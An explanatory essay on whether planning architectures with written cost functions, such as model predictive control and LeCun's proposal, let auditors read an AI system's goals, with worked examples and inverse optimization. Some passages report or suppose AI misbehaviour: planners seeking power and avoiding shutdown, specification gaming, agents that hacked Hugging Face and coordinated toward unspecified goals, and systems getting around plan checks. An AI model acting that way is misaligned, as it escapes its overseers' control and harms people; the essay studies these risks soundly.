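# Can planning architectures with explicit objectives make an AI system's goals auditable?

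## Planners with a written objective and what auditing their goals means

In robotics and control engineering, a planner chooses its actions by search. It predicts the outcomes of many possible action sequences, adds up the cost of each, and picks the sequence with the lowest total. Engineers write the cost as a formula and usually add constraints that every plan must satisfy. *Learning Convex Optimization Control Policies* (Agrawal, Barratt and colleagues, 2019) lists uses of such controllers in robotics, vehicle control, rocket landing, supply chains and finance. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture for general AI based on the same principle.

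Unlike most AI systems, a planner has a cost function written in a file that an auditor (anyone whose job is to establish what a system's goals are) can read. An auditor without the file can use inverse optimization, which means working backwards from the system's decisions to a cost function that makes them the best available. Both methods give the auditor a formula. It is harder to settle whether that formula can be called the system's goals, partly because people use the word "goal" for several different things, and partly because the cost function is only one of the parts that determine what a planner does.

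### The parts of a planner

The planner has four parts. The dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, where a state is a list of numbers describing the situation, such as a car's position and speed. This model can be a few equations from physics or a neural network; a network trained on broad data, such as internet video, is usually called a world model. The cost function assigns a number to each predicted state and action, and lower numbers are better. Constraints forbid some states and actions regardless of their cost, such as a reactor temperature above the safe limit. The optimizer is an algorithm that searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost that the constraints allow.

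Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the whole problem in one line. Starting from the current state x₀, the optimizer looks for the actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ that minimise

g(x₀, u₀) + g(x₁, u₁) + … + g(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + h(xₙ)

while the dynamics model links each state to the next and everything stays within the constraints. The number of steps, n, is the horizon. The function g is the cost of a single step. The function h is the terminal cost, a cost on the last predicted state that stands for everything beyond the horizon. No computer can plan forever, so something has to stand for it, and a poor choice has consequences. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car that approaches an obstacle at speed under a planner with too short a horizon: braking enters the plan too late, and a few steps on there is no plan left that avoids the collision.

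Plans also become outdated, because the world never quite follows the model. The usual remedy is model predictive control (MPC), in which the system plans over a finite horizon, carries out only the first action, measures the new state, and plans again. MPC came out of chemical engineering in the 1970s. Chemical plants have hard safety limits, which engineers can write into the problem as constraints, and they change slowly enough that the computers of the time could replan fast enough. Robots now repeat this cycle tens or hundreds of times a second.

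### One cycle in numbers

Take a room with a heating and cooling system. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, and u the change in temperature that the system produces over the next step, negative for cooling. The dynamics model is

x' = x + u

where x' is the next state, and the cost of each step is

q x² + r u².

The weight q sets the penalty for discomfort, and the weight r sets the penalty for energy use. Because of the squares, being four degrees off is penalized sixteen times as much as being one degree off, and one violent burst of cooling is penalized more than two gentle ones that add up to the same change. Raising q makes the planner bring the room to its target quickly, even if that takes a lot of energy, while raising r makes it let the room drift there slowly.

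Suppose both weights are 1, the horizon is two steps, the terminal cost is q x² on the last state, and there are no constraints. The room starts 10 degrees too warm. Doing nothing would cost 100 for each of the three states, or 300 in total. Removing all 10 degrees at once would cost 100 for the starting state and 100 for the effort, or 200 in total. The optimizer instead cools the room by 6 degrees and then by 2, which leaves it 4 degrees too warm after the first step and 2 after the second, for a total cost of 160.

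The system cools by 6. The model predicted that the room would then be 4 degrees too warm, but someone opened a door and the thermometer shows it is 5 degrees too warm. The planner drops the rest of its old plan (cool by 2) and plans again from 5. The new plan is to cool by 3 and then by 1, so the system cools by 3, measures again and makes another plan. Gammelli and colleagues point out that new measurements affect the decision only because the planner discards most of each plan.

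The weights strongly affect the size of the first move. With r at 10 and q at 1, the first move from 10 degrees shrinks from 6 to about 1.6. With q at 10 and r at 1, it grows to about 9.2. With both at 10 it is 6 again, because multiplying the whole cost by a constant does not change which plan has the lowest cost. Nobody could therefore tell a planner with both weights at 10 from one with both at 1 by watching them.

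### What a trained policy lacks

With q = r = 1 and a two-step horizon, the planner's first action is always −0.6 times the current x. An engineer could therefore replace the model, the cost and the optimizer with the single number −0.6 and get a controller that controls the room in exactly the same way but contains no q or r to read.

A trained policy maps observations directly to actions, using parameters that training has set so that it acts well. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) describes a trade-off between MPC, which solves its problem online at every step and can enforce constraints explicitly, and reinforcement learning, which does most of its optimisation beforehand and leaves a policy that takes very little computation to run. Reinforcement learning also has a written objective, the reward that the training algorithm maximises. But the finished policy does not compute that reward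 when it acts, so an auditor who reads the reward learns directly about the training process and can only infer things about the policy.

Many current robots work this way. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes vision–language–action policies, which turn camera images and a spoken or typed instruction into robot actions. Adding a world model does not by itself make such a policy a planner. The robot model in *Fast-WAM* (2026) learns to predict future video during training, but in use it goes straight from observation to action without generating predictions. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) is closer to a planner. Its model learns a distribution over future trajectories together with their value, and uses that in place of an explicit search over actions. Something like planning may well happen inside it, but the value is learned rather than computed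 from an engineer's written formula for a good outcome. An auditor should therefore check whether the running system computes a written cost over predicted outcomes and chooses actions by it.

### Three meanings of "goal"

Even when a system has a written cost and chooses by it, "the goal" can mean three things. The stated objective is the cost function and constraints written into the planner. The intended goal is what the designers or users want the system to bring about. An effective objective is one that correctly predicts the system's choices over a specified range of situations.

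*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a robot that has to move a mug. An extended version shows how the intended goal, the stated objective and the effective objective can differ. The intended goal of the people in the kitchen is to have the mug on the shelf within a reasonable time and nothing broken, including the mug. The engineers' stated objective is a formula that penalises distance from the right spot on the shelf, slowness, and coming too close to other objects. It has no term for how hard the mug lands, so dropping it the last ten centimetres may well be the plan with the lowest penalty. Now suppose the robot plans only one second ahead and a row of glasses stands in the way. A detour would first carry the mug away from the shelf, and the benefit would arrive only after the second is up. Holding still has a lower penalty within that second, so the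 robot stops in front of the glasses and stays there each time it replans, although the stated objective, added up over the whole task, favours the detour. To predict this robot, an auditor would need something like "get closer within the next second and keep clear of objects", which is its effective objective, at least on cluttered counters. On an empty counter, the effective objective might be impossible to tell from the stated one, which is why the definition asks for a named range of situations.

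The stuck robot is invented, but a simulated car has shown the same pattern. In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) gave the car the full cost function for a 15-step task but a planning horizon of only 5 steps. The car slowed down and stayed behind a slower vehicle, even though changing lanes had a lower cost over the whole task.

Rudner and Toner call what the designer wants the ideal specification, what the designer implements the design specification, and what the system does the revealed specification. (*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits the distinction between ideal and design specification to Ortega and Maini in 2018.) The first two match the intended goal and the stated objective. The revealed specification differs slightly from the effective objective because it is the observed behaviour itself, whereas an effective objective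 also has to cover situations that nobody has observed yet.

Most of the safety literature is about the gap between what designers write and what they want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework to get the marks. Planners can have the same gap for a more mundane reason, which is that engineers often do not intend the weights to express what they value. Agrawal and colleagues describe the normal practice, in which engineers choose some weights, simulate the controller, score the result on a separate performance metric, adjust the weights and repeat. For an investment portfolio, the metric might be how far its value is likely to fall over some period, which need not appear in the planner's cost function. The final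 weights are the ones that scored well on the metric, so an auditor who reads them as a ranking of priorities may be reading too much into them.

### What counts as a successful audit

A successful audit lets the auditor correctly predict what the system will choose in situations the auditor has not seen, and detect gaps between the stated objective and the intended goal.

Unseen situations matter because past behavior is easy to fit. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) study how to recover a cost function from an MPC controller's actions. They note that a perfect match with the recorded actions guarantees only that the recovered cost reproduces those actions at those states. It might still give the wrong action at the next state. Rudner and Toner add a practical reason,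 which is that the misspecifications that worry them most stay hidden in tests and appear only over long periods or at large scale.

Predicting a system's behavior would not be enough to audit its goals, though. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that rated applicants from one to five stars after training on the résumés of people the company had already hired. After several months, engineers found that it marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool was not a planner, but the same problem applies to planners. Someone could have predicted every rating and still missed that the tool favored applicants who resembled past hires, when the company wanted strong candidates. Noticing that mismatch requires a description of the intended goal, which people have to provide because even full access to the system would not reveal it.

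An audit can succeed without finding the one true objective, so finding it need not be a third requirement. The compatible set (often called the "feasible set" in the literature) is the set of all objectives that explain the observations equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a large set is harmless as long as all its members lead to the same outcome in the intended use. An auditor uses the set to answer a question about the system, so the audit can succeed if every member implies the same answer.

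In the room example, how confidently an auditor can predict the planner's behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose the cooler is weak, able to change the temperature by at most 1 degree per step, and the planner looks only one step ahead. The planner then minimises r u² + q (x + u)², so it cools the room by q/(q + r) times x, or by 1 degree if that is less. During a heatwave, when the room is always at least 10 degrees too warm, an auditor sees it cool by 1 degree at every step. Any r up to nine times q fits those records. For every weighting in this compatible set, the cooler runs flat out when the room is 15 degrees too warm, so the auditor can predict that confidently while knowing very little about the weights. When the room is 1 degree too warm, the compatible weightings give anything from 0.1 degrees of cooling to almost 1, and the heatwave records can't narrow that range.

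Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a sensible way to handle that second kind of question, which is to give the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the whole set and report the size of that error. Here the answer would be 0.55 degrees, with an error of at most 0.45. They criticize most existing methods for picking an arbitrary member of the set, treating it as the truth, and not estimating how wrong it might be. Their own guarantee holds only if the true objective is in the set. If the planner also has a cost for running the fan at night, and the auditor considered only q and r, the error could exceed 0.45.

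### Two kinds of auditor

The size of the compatible set depends heavily on what the auditor can access. An outsider sees only the states the system passed through and the actions it took. For an MPC system, this record shows little of the planning, because the system carries out only the first action of each plan. In the first room example, the outsider would see the system cool by 6 at 10 degrees and by 3 at 5 degrees, but would not see the abandoned plan to cool by 2. Jin and colleagues work from this kind of record, although their observer also knows the dynamics and the horizon, which a real outsider might have to guess.

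An insider can read the cost function and run the planner. They can see whole plans with their total costs, and can set x to 1 or −30 without waiting for the weather to produce those values. They can also change one part at a time and see the effect on the action. Jain and colleagues did something similar in their driving simulator, where they ran the planner under 85 candidate cost functions and scored each one by how the car then behaved.

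An auditor who reads a planner's objective without running the planner learns less than it might seem. Suppose a company shares only the room planner's cost function, with q = r = 1. When the room is 10 degrees too warm, a planner with these weights cools it by 5 degrees if its horizon is one step and by 6 if its horizon is two steps, and the amount approaches about 6.2 as the horizon grows.

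## The argument that a written objective makes goals readable

The room planner's objective is easy to read because it is one short formula about one temperature. LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes using the same loop of predicting, scoring and replanning in machines that learn about the world as animals do. Most of the design consists of trained neural networks, but one small part, the intrinsic cost, stays fixed. An auditor would hope to read the system's goals in that fixed part.

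### LeCun's architecture

In a hospital delivery robot, for example, a perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state. This state is a long list of numbers whose meaning a network has learned and nobody has labelled, whereas the state in the room example was a temperature in degrees. The world model predicts how the list will change, and can return several predictions when more than one outcome is possible, such as when a patient might step left or right.

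LeCun calls the cost of a state its energy and explains it as the robot's level of discomfort. The cost module that computes it has two halves, each a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁ IC₁(s) + … + uₖ ICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁ TC₁(s) + … + vₗ TCₗ(s)

Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost (IC), and training never changes it. LeCun suggests terms for it such as low battery charge, external force overloads, curiosity, the company and praise of humans, and the pain of humans nearby. He insists on keeping this half of the cost fixed because the system might otherwise drift toward bad behaviour.

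TC is the critic, a trained module that estimates future intrinsic cost. The robot remembers past states together with the intrinsic cost at each of them. In the simplest version of training, the critic takes a remembered state s and adjusts its parameters to shrink

(IC(s′) − TC(s))²

where s′ is the state the robot reached some steps after s. If the battery has run low after several trips to the far wing, the critic learns to put a cost on setting out for the far wing half charged. This is much the same job as that of the terminal cost.

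The actor does the optimizer's job of searching for the cheapest sequence of actions. LeCun points out that the whole cycle is MPC, except that the system learns its world model and its cost function. (He must mean the critic half of the cost, since the other half never learns.)

He calls this way of acting Mode-2, and it is slow. In Mode-1, a trained policy acts without planning. The robot can train that policy to copy the results of its own planning, so a skill that requires planning at first may later run without it.

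The last module, the configurator, sets up all the others for each task. It chooses the weights u and v and picks subgoals. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. He warns against letting it change the intrinsic cost in elaborate ways, because the robot's basic drives, including any safety terms, might become hard to control. He suggests that adjusting the weights may be enough for the intrinsic cost, with more flexible changes confined to the critic.

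### What "by construction" can guarantee

LeCun has since made stronger claims for the design. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he promised systems that can learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said that built-in guardrails would make such systems safe by construction, and compared the remaining risk to that of air travel. He made his firmest claim in a February 2026 post, reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), where he said that "by construction, the system *must* fulfill the goal we give it" and must also obey its guardrails.

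The construction guarantees that in Mode-2 the robot carries out the first part of the lowest-cost plan the actor found, with cost calculated from the world model's predictions. Showing that the robot "must fulfill the goal" takes several more steps. One of them involves the guardrails, which the 2026 post calls constraints but the 2022 paper implements as cost terms.

Suppose the robot can reach a ward in 20 seconds by squeezing past a patient, or in 90 seconds by a detour. Its objective adds 1 point for each second and 50 points for passing within half a metre of a person, and it picks the route with the fewest points. The direct route totals 70 and the detour 90, so the robot squeezes past. The penalty prevents this only when it is larger than the number of points the robot saves by passing close. If the engineers write the half-metre rule as a constraint instead, the robot takes the detour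 however long the delay. But the constraint applies to predicted positions, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the patient will step aside, the robot can still take the direct route.

### The dispute with Bengio

LeCun wrote the February post to rebut Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Geoffrey Hinton. By LeCun's account, Bengio had told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun replied that no system can do anything useful without an objective. Both men think large language models are unsafe. LeCun says this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

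Bengio's own version of the argument is more careful. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compares the predictor he wants to the laws of physics, which describe how the world works without favouring any outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote with colleagues, proposes this "Scientist AI" and describes it as having no persistent goals. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that a network that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but the same network is an agent if its outputs are labelled "moves".

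Bengio has moved towards agents. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview recorded in April, reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. His position is therefore closer to LeCun's than the February exchange suggests. LeCun's planner needs a world model that predicts without favouring any outcome, which is what Bengio is trying to build. An agent made from Bengio's predictor would still need somebody to supply a standard for choosing its actions.

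LeCun and Bengio also disagree about what recent AI agents were pursuing. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun told Emily Forlini that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, about that summer's incidents, describes agents that coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Both may be right if LeCun means the assigned task and Bengio means what the agents did along the way. No cost function can settle this, because agents built on language models don't choose their actions by minimising one. With a planner, an auditor could at least compute how the attack would have scored under the written objective and compare it with the alternatives.

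### Four premises

LeCun's claim is about control: the system will do what its objective specifies. An auditor needs a claim about reading, which is that someone who reads the objective can tell what the system will do, including in situations that nobody has tried. That follows if four things are true:

1. The system's behaviour results from minimising the stated objective.
2. The terms of the objective refer to what a human reader takes them to mean.
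3. The model and the optimizer are good enough for predicted cost to track real outcomes.
4. No other part of the system carries goals.

**Behaviour comes from minimising the objective.** In LeCun's design this is true only in Mode-2. A robot running on reflexes computes and stores its discomfort but doesn't use it to choose actions, so the auditor would need to know which mode produced each action. The auditor would also need the weights, which the configurator can change. If it halves the weight on each second, the total for the direct route to the ward drops to 60 and the total for the detour to 45, so the robot now takes the detour. Someone who has read every term of the intrinsic cost, but not the rule for setting the weights, knows what can affect the robot's choice but can't predict its route.

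**The terms mean what they appear to mean.** This premise is fairly safe for a term for battery charge, since a sensor measures the charge. No sensor measures human pain, so a term with that name has to get its value from a trained network whose output an engineer has merely labelled "human pain". The premise needs evidence that the value tracks what the term names across all the states the planner could bring about, a much wider range than any test data covers. Even a simple formula has this problem if its input is the unlabelled list of numbers from the perception module, and researchers have begun to run experiments on planners with objectives of that kind.

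**Predicted cost tracks real outcomes.** The predictions only need to rank plans correctly. If the world model underestimates the travel time of every route by ten seconds, the robot still chooses the same route. But if it underestimates only the route through the crowded ward, the robot will keep choosing that route, and someone reading the cost function would not have predicted this. Search makes the problem worse. A plan can have the lowest predicted cost because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the more plans the actor tries, the more chances it has to find one of the model's mistakes.

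LeCun acknowledges seven sources of uncertainty, from a chaotic world to a model trained on too little data, and concedes that the actor's search may fail when the cost changes abruptly with the action. An auditor would need to know how large the errors are in the relevant situations, and whether they are large enough to change which of two plans ranks higher.

The argument also assumes that nothing except the written objective contains goals, which looks like the hardest premise to satisfy in LeCun's own design. The critic is supposed to forecast intrinsic cost, but the configurator can also use it to steer the robot towards a subgoal. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, treat changes in the critic as the influence of culture, norms and other people. If a robot's norms are in its critic, an auditor who reads only the intrinsic cost will miss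 them.

The world model may also acquire preferences. LeCun makes every module differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in any module would change the cost, and he wants to use this for learning as well as planning. A world model trained to lower the cost as well as to predict accurately could end up forecasting low-cost futures instead of likely ones. To satisfy the premise, engineers would have to train the world model only on prediction error and the critic only on the accuracy of its own forecasts, then check that neither had learned preferences anyway. What critics and other learned parts pick up in practice is an empirical question.

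### Support from the alignment literature

People who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend) saw the appeal of this architecture early. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (Vendrov, 2022) argued that it makes interpretability, the work of finding out what a network's internal numbers represent, "much easier". The planner keeps its predicted states in a known place. If researchers can decode them, they can see what the system is about to do and stop any plan whose predicted states include a catastrophe before the system takes its first action. Vendrov thinks a sufficiently powerful system could learn to get around such checks, but that the people doing the checking would have a big advantage. Unlike a policy network's actions, each of the planner's actions also has a clear causal explanation, which is that the planner predicted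 it would lead to a particular low-cost state.

This is mainly an argument for reading plans, and it helps an auditor who can run the system far more than one who has only the file. Vendrov is rather pessimistic about the objective itself. The hard-coded drives are simple and most of the intelligence is in the world model, so he expects that nobody will be able to predict from the design whether the system will behave safely. He recommends heavy testing after training.

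He also doubts that the modules will keep to their roles. If engineers train them together, the world model or the configurator could learn policies of its own, and the system would be less transparent than it looks in its diagram. Some commenters were more sceptical. One objected that the system is still a pile of vectors produced by gradient descent, with a cost function that may have no clear meaning in the model's own terms. Another said that interpretability looks extraordinarily hard in this approach and even harder in others.

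In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth considers a trained network that nobody designed as a planner. He supposes that training has produced a general search process inside it, and that the network's internal concepts roughly match human ones. Researchers could then find the search process and the concept they want the AI to aim at, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It would remove the problem of the network having a hidden target of its own, but Wentworth is clear that researchers would still have to choose a good target.

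LeCun's architecture would make the search process trivial to find, because the actor is a separate module whose target is the cost function. Finding the right concept would remain as hard as before, since an engineer who wants to write "human pain" into the cost function has to locate that concept in the learned representation.

The main objection in the comments was that efficient search isn't easy to separate from its goal. A network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, in which case most of the selection happens in whatever process proposes those ten. Another commenter pointed out that the chess program Stockfish is fast because it uses shortcuts that work only for winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless.

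Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide wherever the exit is. People also constantly retarget their own search to new goals. A colleague of his, for example, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and get books shipped abroad by Christmas.

LeCun's planner has shortcuts of both kinds. The world model would be useful for any goal, but the critic has learned to forecast one particular intrinsic cost, and the actor may begin its search from a plan suggested by a trained policy. If engineers changed the intrinsic cost without retraining the critic and the policy, the robot would search for ways to achieve the new goal among plans suited to the old one. Changing the cost would be a good test for an auditor with access, because behaviour that stays the same after a large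 change in the written cost must come from something other than that cost.

### Byrnes's objection

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that an architecture like this might work, but he objects to the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows what code to write for it if the resulting AI has to be controllable or kind and also capable of, say, human-level science.

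He begins with hunger, which for a robot is a cost on low battery charge. A capable planner will predict that people might one day decline to recharge it. Plans to secure its own power supply or flatter the staff then have a lower expected cost. Pain and curiosity terms favour similar plans. Deleting all three terms would not help much, because a goal such as designing a better solar cell also favours gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This pattern is usually called instrumental convergence.

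LeCun had dismissed that worry years earlier. In an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Byrnes complains that nobody has yet produced an objective known to be better.

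LeCun's paper mentions kinder terms, such as one for perceiving joy in nearby humans, only in passing, so Byrnes works out how an engineer might build them. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human praising me right now?" Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. If the robot then strapped people into beds on a heroin drip, and they deliriously praised it for keeping the drip running, the frozen network might well give this scene the highest score.

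Byrnes offers that outcome as an example, not a prediction. He argues that the network has to score situations far from anything in its training video, while the planner searches for whatever situations score best. The critic has the same problem when it predicts the cost of plans unlike anything in its memory.

Most readers have taken this as an argument about how to write a good objective, and the part about hunger is one. It counts against LeCun's safety claim but somewhat supports readability, since a dangerous cost function can still be perfectly legible. Byrnes read a list of proposed cost terms and worked out what a capable planner would do with them in situations no such system has faced, which is what an auditor hopes to do.

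However, even if the designers published every parameter of the frozen scoring network, a reader still wouldn't know how it scores the people on the drip. LeCun's requirement that the intrinsic cost be immutable keeps it from changing after the audit, but doesn't make it any easier to understand.

One commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal variables, not raw video as Byrnes had assumed, which might make some failures less likely. Byrnes agreed that it might, but saw two new problems. People would have to label states of a network that they can't interpret, and the variables would keep shifting as the world model learned, while the cost module had to stay fixed. A commenter proposed training separate networks to translate the internal states into text, and slowing the world model's learning until the humans and the rest of the system could keep up.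 That might work, but an auditor would then have to trust the translation networks.

Byrnes sees a benefit in having separate parts because, even if the world model and the critic are each "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers", researchers know where each one is in memory, what it is for and how training updates it. A sceptic answered that the parts' labels could mislead, since the actor and the critic may each develop some understanding of the world and some planning ability of their own. The critic may also never learn to forecast accurately, and the actor may end up optimising something other than the critic's output.

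Another reader asked whether the human equivalent of an intrinsic cost might be too complex to write down. Byrnes guessed that it would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps the low thousands. An auditor could read that much in a day or two, but nobody yet knows what the pseudocode would contain.

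## When decisions reveal the objective behind them

An auditor who can't read a planner's cost function, or who wants to check it against the planner's behaviour, can use inverse optimization, which infers an objective from decisions. Researchers mostly apply it to people and firms, for instance to learn what experienced drivers care about from the routes they choose, but it works on anything that chooses by optimizing. Its basic results concern single decisions. Systems that act over time bring further difficulties, but the single-decision case is enough to show when a recovered objective can predict anything new.

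### The forward problem and its inverse

Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of the field, start from the forward problem, which is the problem the decision-maker supposedly solves:

minimise f(x, θ) subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0

Here x is the decision, θ is a list of unknown numbers in the cost function (usually weights), and each g is a constraint. The inverse problem is to find every θ that makes an observed decision x̂ optimal. Those values of θ form the compatible set.

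Testing a candidate θ directly would mean comparing x̂ with every other allowed decision, and there are usually infinitely many. Most methods instead use the KKT conditions (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), which need only x̂ itself. They give each constraint a number λᵢ, its multiplier, and require that:

1. x̂ satisfies every constraint;
2. no multiplier is negative;
3. λᵢ gᵢ(x̂) = 0 for every constraint, so that only a constraint x̂ presses against can have a positive multiplier;
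4. ∇f(x̂, θ) + λ₁∇g₁(x̂) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(x̂) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a function rises fastest. An analogy is a ball at rest on a tilted tray with walls. The slope pulls the ball one way, and the walls it touches push back. Walls can't pull, and a wall the ball doesn't touch has no effect. The forward problem is to work out where the ball will stop from the tilt, while the inverse problem is to work out the tilt from where the ball stopped.

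If the cost is linear or bowl-shaped and the region of allowed decisions has no dents or holes, the conditions hold at exactly the optimal decisions, apart from some unusual cases. They are also convenient for inferring θ from a known decision x̂, because only θ and the multipliers are then unknown. If θ consists of weights on known cost terms, every condition is linear in these unknowns.

An objective is identifiable if it is the only one in the compatible set, up to harmless changes such as rescaling. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the simplest such case, in which different values of θ always lead to different decisions, so ordinary statistical theory applies. In many optimization problems, however, different values of θ can lead to the same decision.

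### Trivial answers

Setting θ to zero fits any record of decisions, because every decision then has an objective value of zero and is therefore optimal. An inverse problem that allows this answer is called degenerate. The record also cannot determine the scale of θ, because multiplying θ by any positive number changes no choice, as with the room planner's weights.

*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) deals with both by requiring the vector θ to have length 1. This excludes zero, which has length 0, and keeps exactly one member of each family of multiples. The discarded multiples would have led to the same choices as the one kept, so discarding them loses nothing and teaches the auditor nothing about the system.

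Another common normalisation requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. This is riskier because it assumes that the auditor already knows which quantities the system is trying to reduce. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) gives an example in which a system minimises θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ can't be negative and x₂ can't exceed x₁, and chooses (0, 0). Under the length rule, infinitely many weightings explain the choice. Some have a negative θ₂, which means that raising x₂ improves the objective, but not by enough to offset the increase in x₁ it requires. The non-negative rule leaves only (1, 0), so an auditor might report that the system provably gives x₂ no weight, even though only the normalisation ruled out the other weightings.

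### A decision that many objectives explain

Suppose a planner schedules production in a small factory with two machines, each available for 4 hours a day. A batch of the first product takes 1 hour on machine A and 2 hours on machine B. A batch of the second takes 2 hours on A and 1 hour on B. The planner chooses the numbers of batches, x₁ and x₂, to maximise their total value (which is the same as minimising its negative):

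maximise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂

subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0

The auditor knows the machines but not the values c₁ and c₂, and sees the planner make 4/3 of a batch of each product. Both machines are then fully booked, so both may have positive multipliers, and the fourth KKT condition becomes

c₁ = λA + 2λB and c₂ = 2λA + λB.

Solving for the multipliers gives λA = (2c₂ − c₁)/3 and λB = (2c₁ − c₂)/3. Neither is negative as long as c₁/c₂ is between 1/2 and 2. The auditor has therefore learned only that neither product is worth more than twice as much as the other. Watching longer wouldn't help, because the planner would make the same decision every day.

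Two candidates from this range are c = (1.9, 1) and c = (1, 1.9), and both explain the whole record perfectly. If the factory loses storage and can keep only two batches a day, the new constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 rules out the old plan of (4/3, 4/3). The planner then makes only the first product, (2, 0), with c = (1.9, 1), and only the second, (0, 2), with c = (1, 1.9). Each candidate was an effective objective for the original factory, but at most one is an effective objective for the factory with less storage.

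An auditor who has to name a single objective could choose one from the middle of the compatible set. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose the incenter, the direction furthest from the set's edges. An alternative from earlier work, the circumcenter, minimizes the largest possible angle to the true objective, but Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that it is intractable to compute in general. In the factory, both are c = (1, 1). That is a sensible guess, but under the storage limit it assigns the same value to every way of filling the store, so it does not predict which product the factory will make.

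In its overview of the field, *Uniqueness and reconstruction of reciprocal constitutive generators from equilibrium response maps* (2026) describes the same sequence in general terms. Observations narrow the possible objectives to a set, normalisation removes the trivial ones, and the modeller's assumptions determine the final choice. If an auditor reports only that choice, the assumptions behind it will look like findings.

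### The normal cone

The factory is typical. When the cost is linear, each constraint has a normal, an arrow at right angles to its boundary. For the two machines these are (1, 2) and (2, 1). The objectives that explain a decision are exactly the combinations, with non-negative multipliers, of the normals of the constraints that the decision presses against. Mathematicians call this set the normal cone. (It is a cone because any positive multiple of a member is also a member.)

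A ball in a corner of the tray stays there under a range of tilts. If the ball rests partway along a straight wall, the tray must be tilted directly toward that wall, and if it rests away from the walls, the tray must be flat. Similarly, a decision at a corner fits many objectives, a decision partway along an edge fixes the direction of the objective, and a decision in the interior fits only the zero objective.

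The shape of the corner also affects how much a decision reveals. The factory's original corner is blunt, with a cone of about 37 degrees, while the corner at (2, 0) under the storage limit is sharp, with a cone of 135 degrees. An auditor who had only seen the factory with limited storage would know that the first product is worth at least as much as the second, but couldn't rule out that the second has zero or even negative value.

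Decisions along an edge would be far more useful to an auditor, but they almost never occur. Ahmadi and colleagues show that if a linear problem has a bounded region of allowed decisions, and its cost vector is drawn at random from any distribution with a density, then the best decision is a single corner with probability one. The exceptions are cost vectors at right angles to a line between two corners, which fill only finitely many slices of zero thickness in the space of possible costs. At a corner the cone always has full dimension, and repeated observations cannot shrink it. A related obstacle, reported in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018), is that the standard condition for recovering the true objective from noisy data often fails when every data point comes from the same linear problem.

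Changing the problem shrinks the set of compatible objectives. Each new set of constraints gives a new cone of compatible objectives, and the true objective must lie in all of them. If the auditor sees the factory make 4/3 of each product before the storage cut and (2, 0) after it, then c₁/c₂ must lie between 1 and 2, which is half the old range measured by angle. An insider could pose such problems deliberately.

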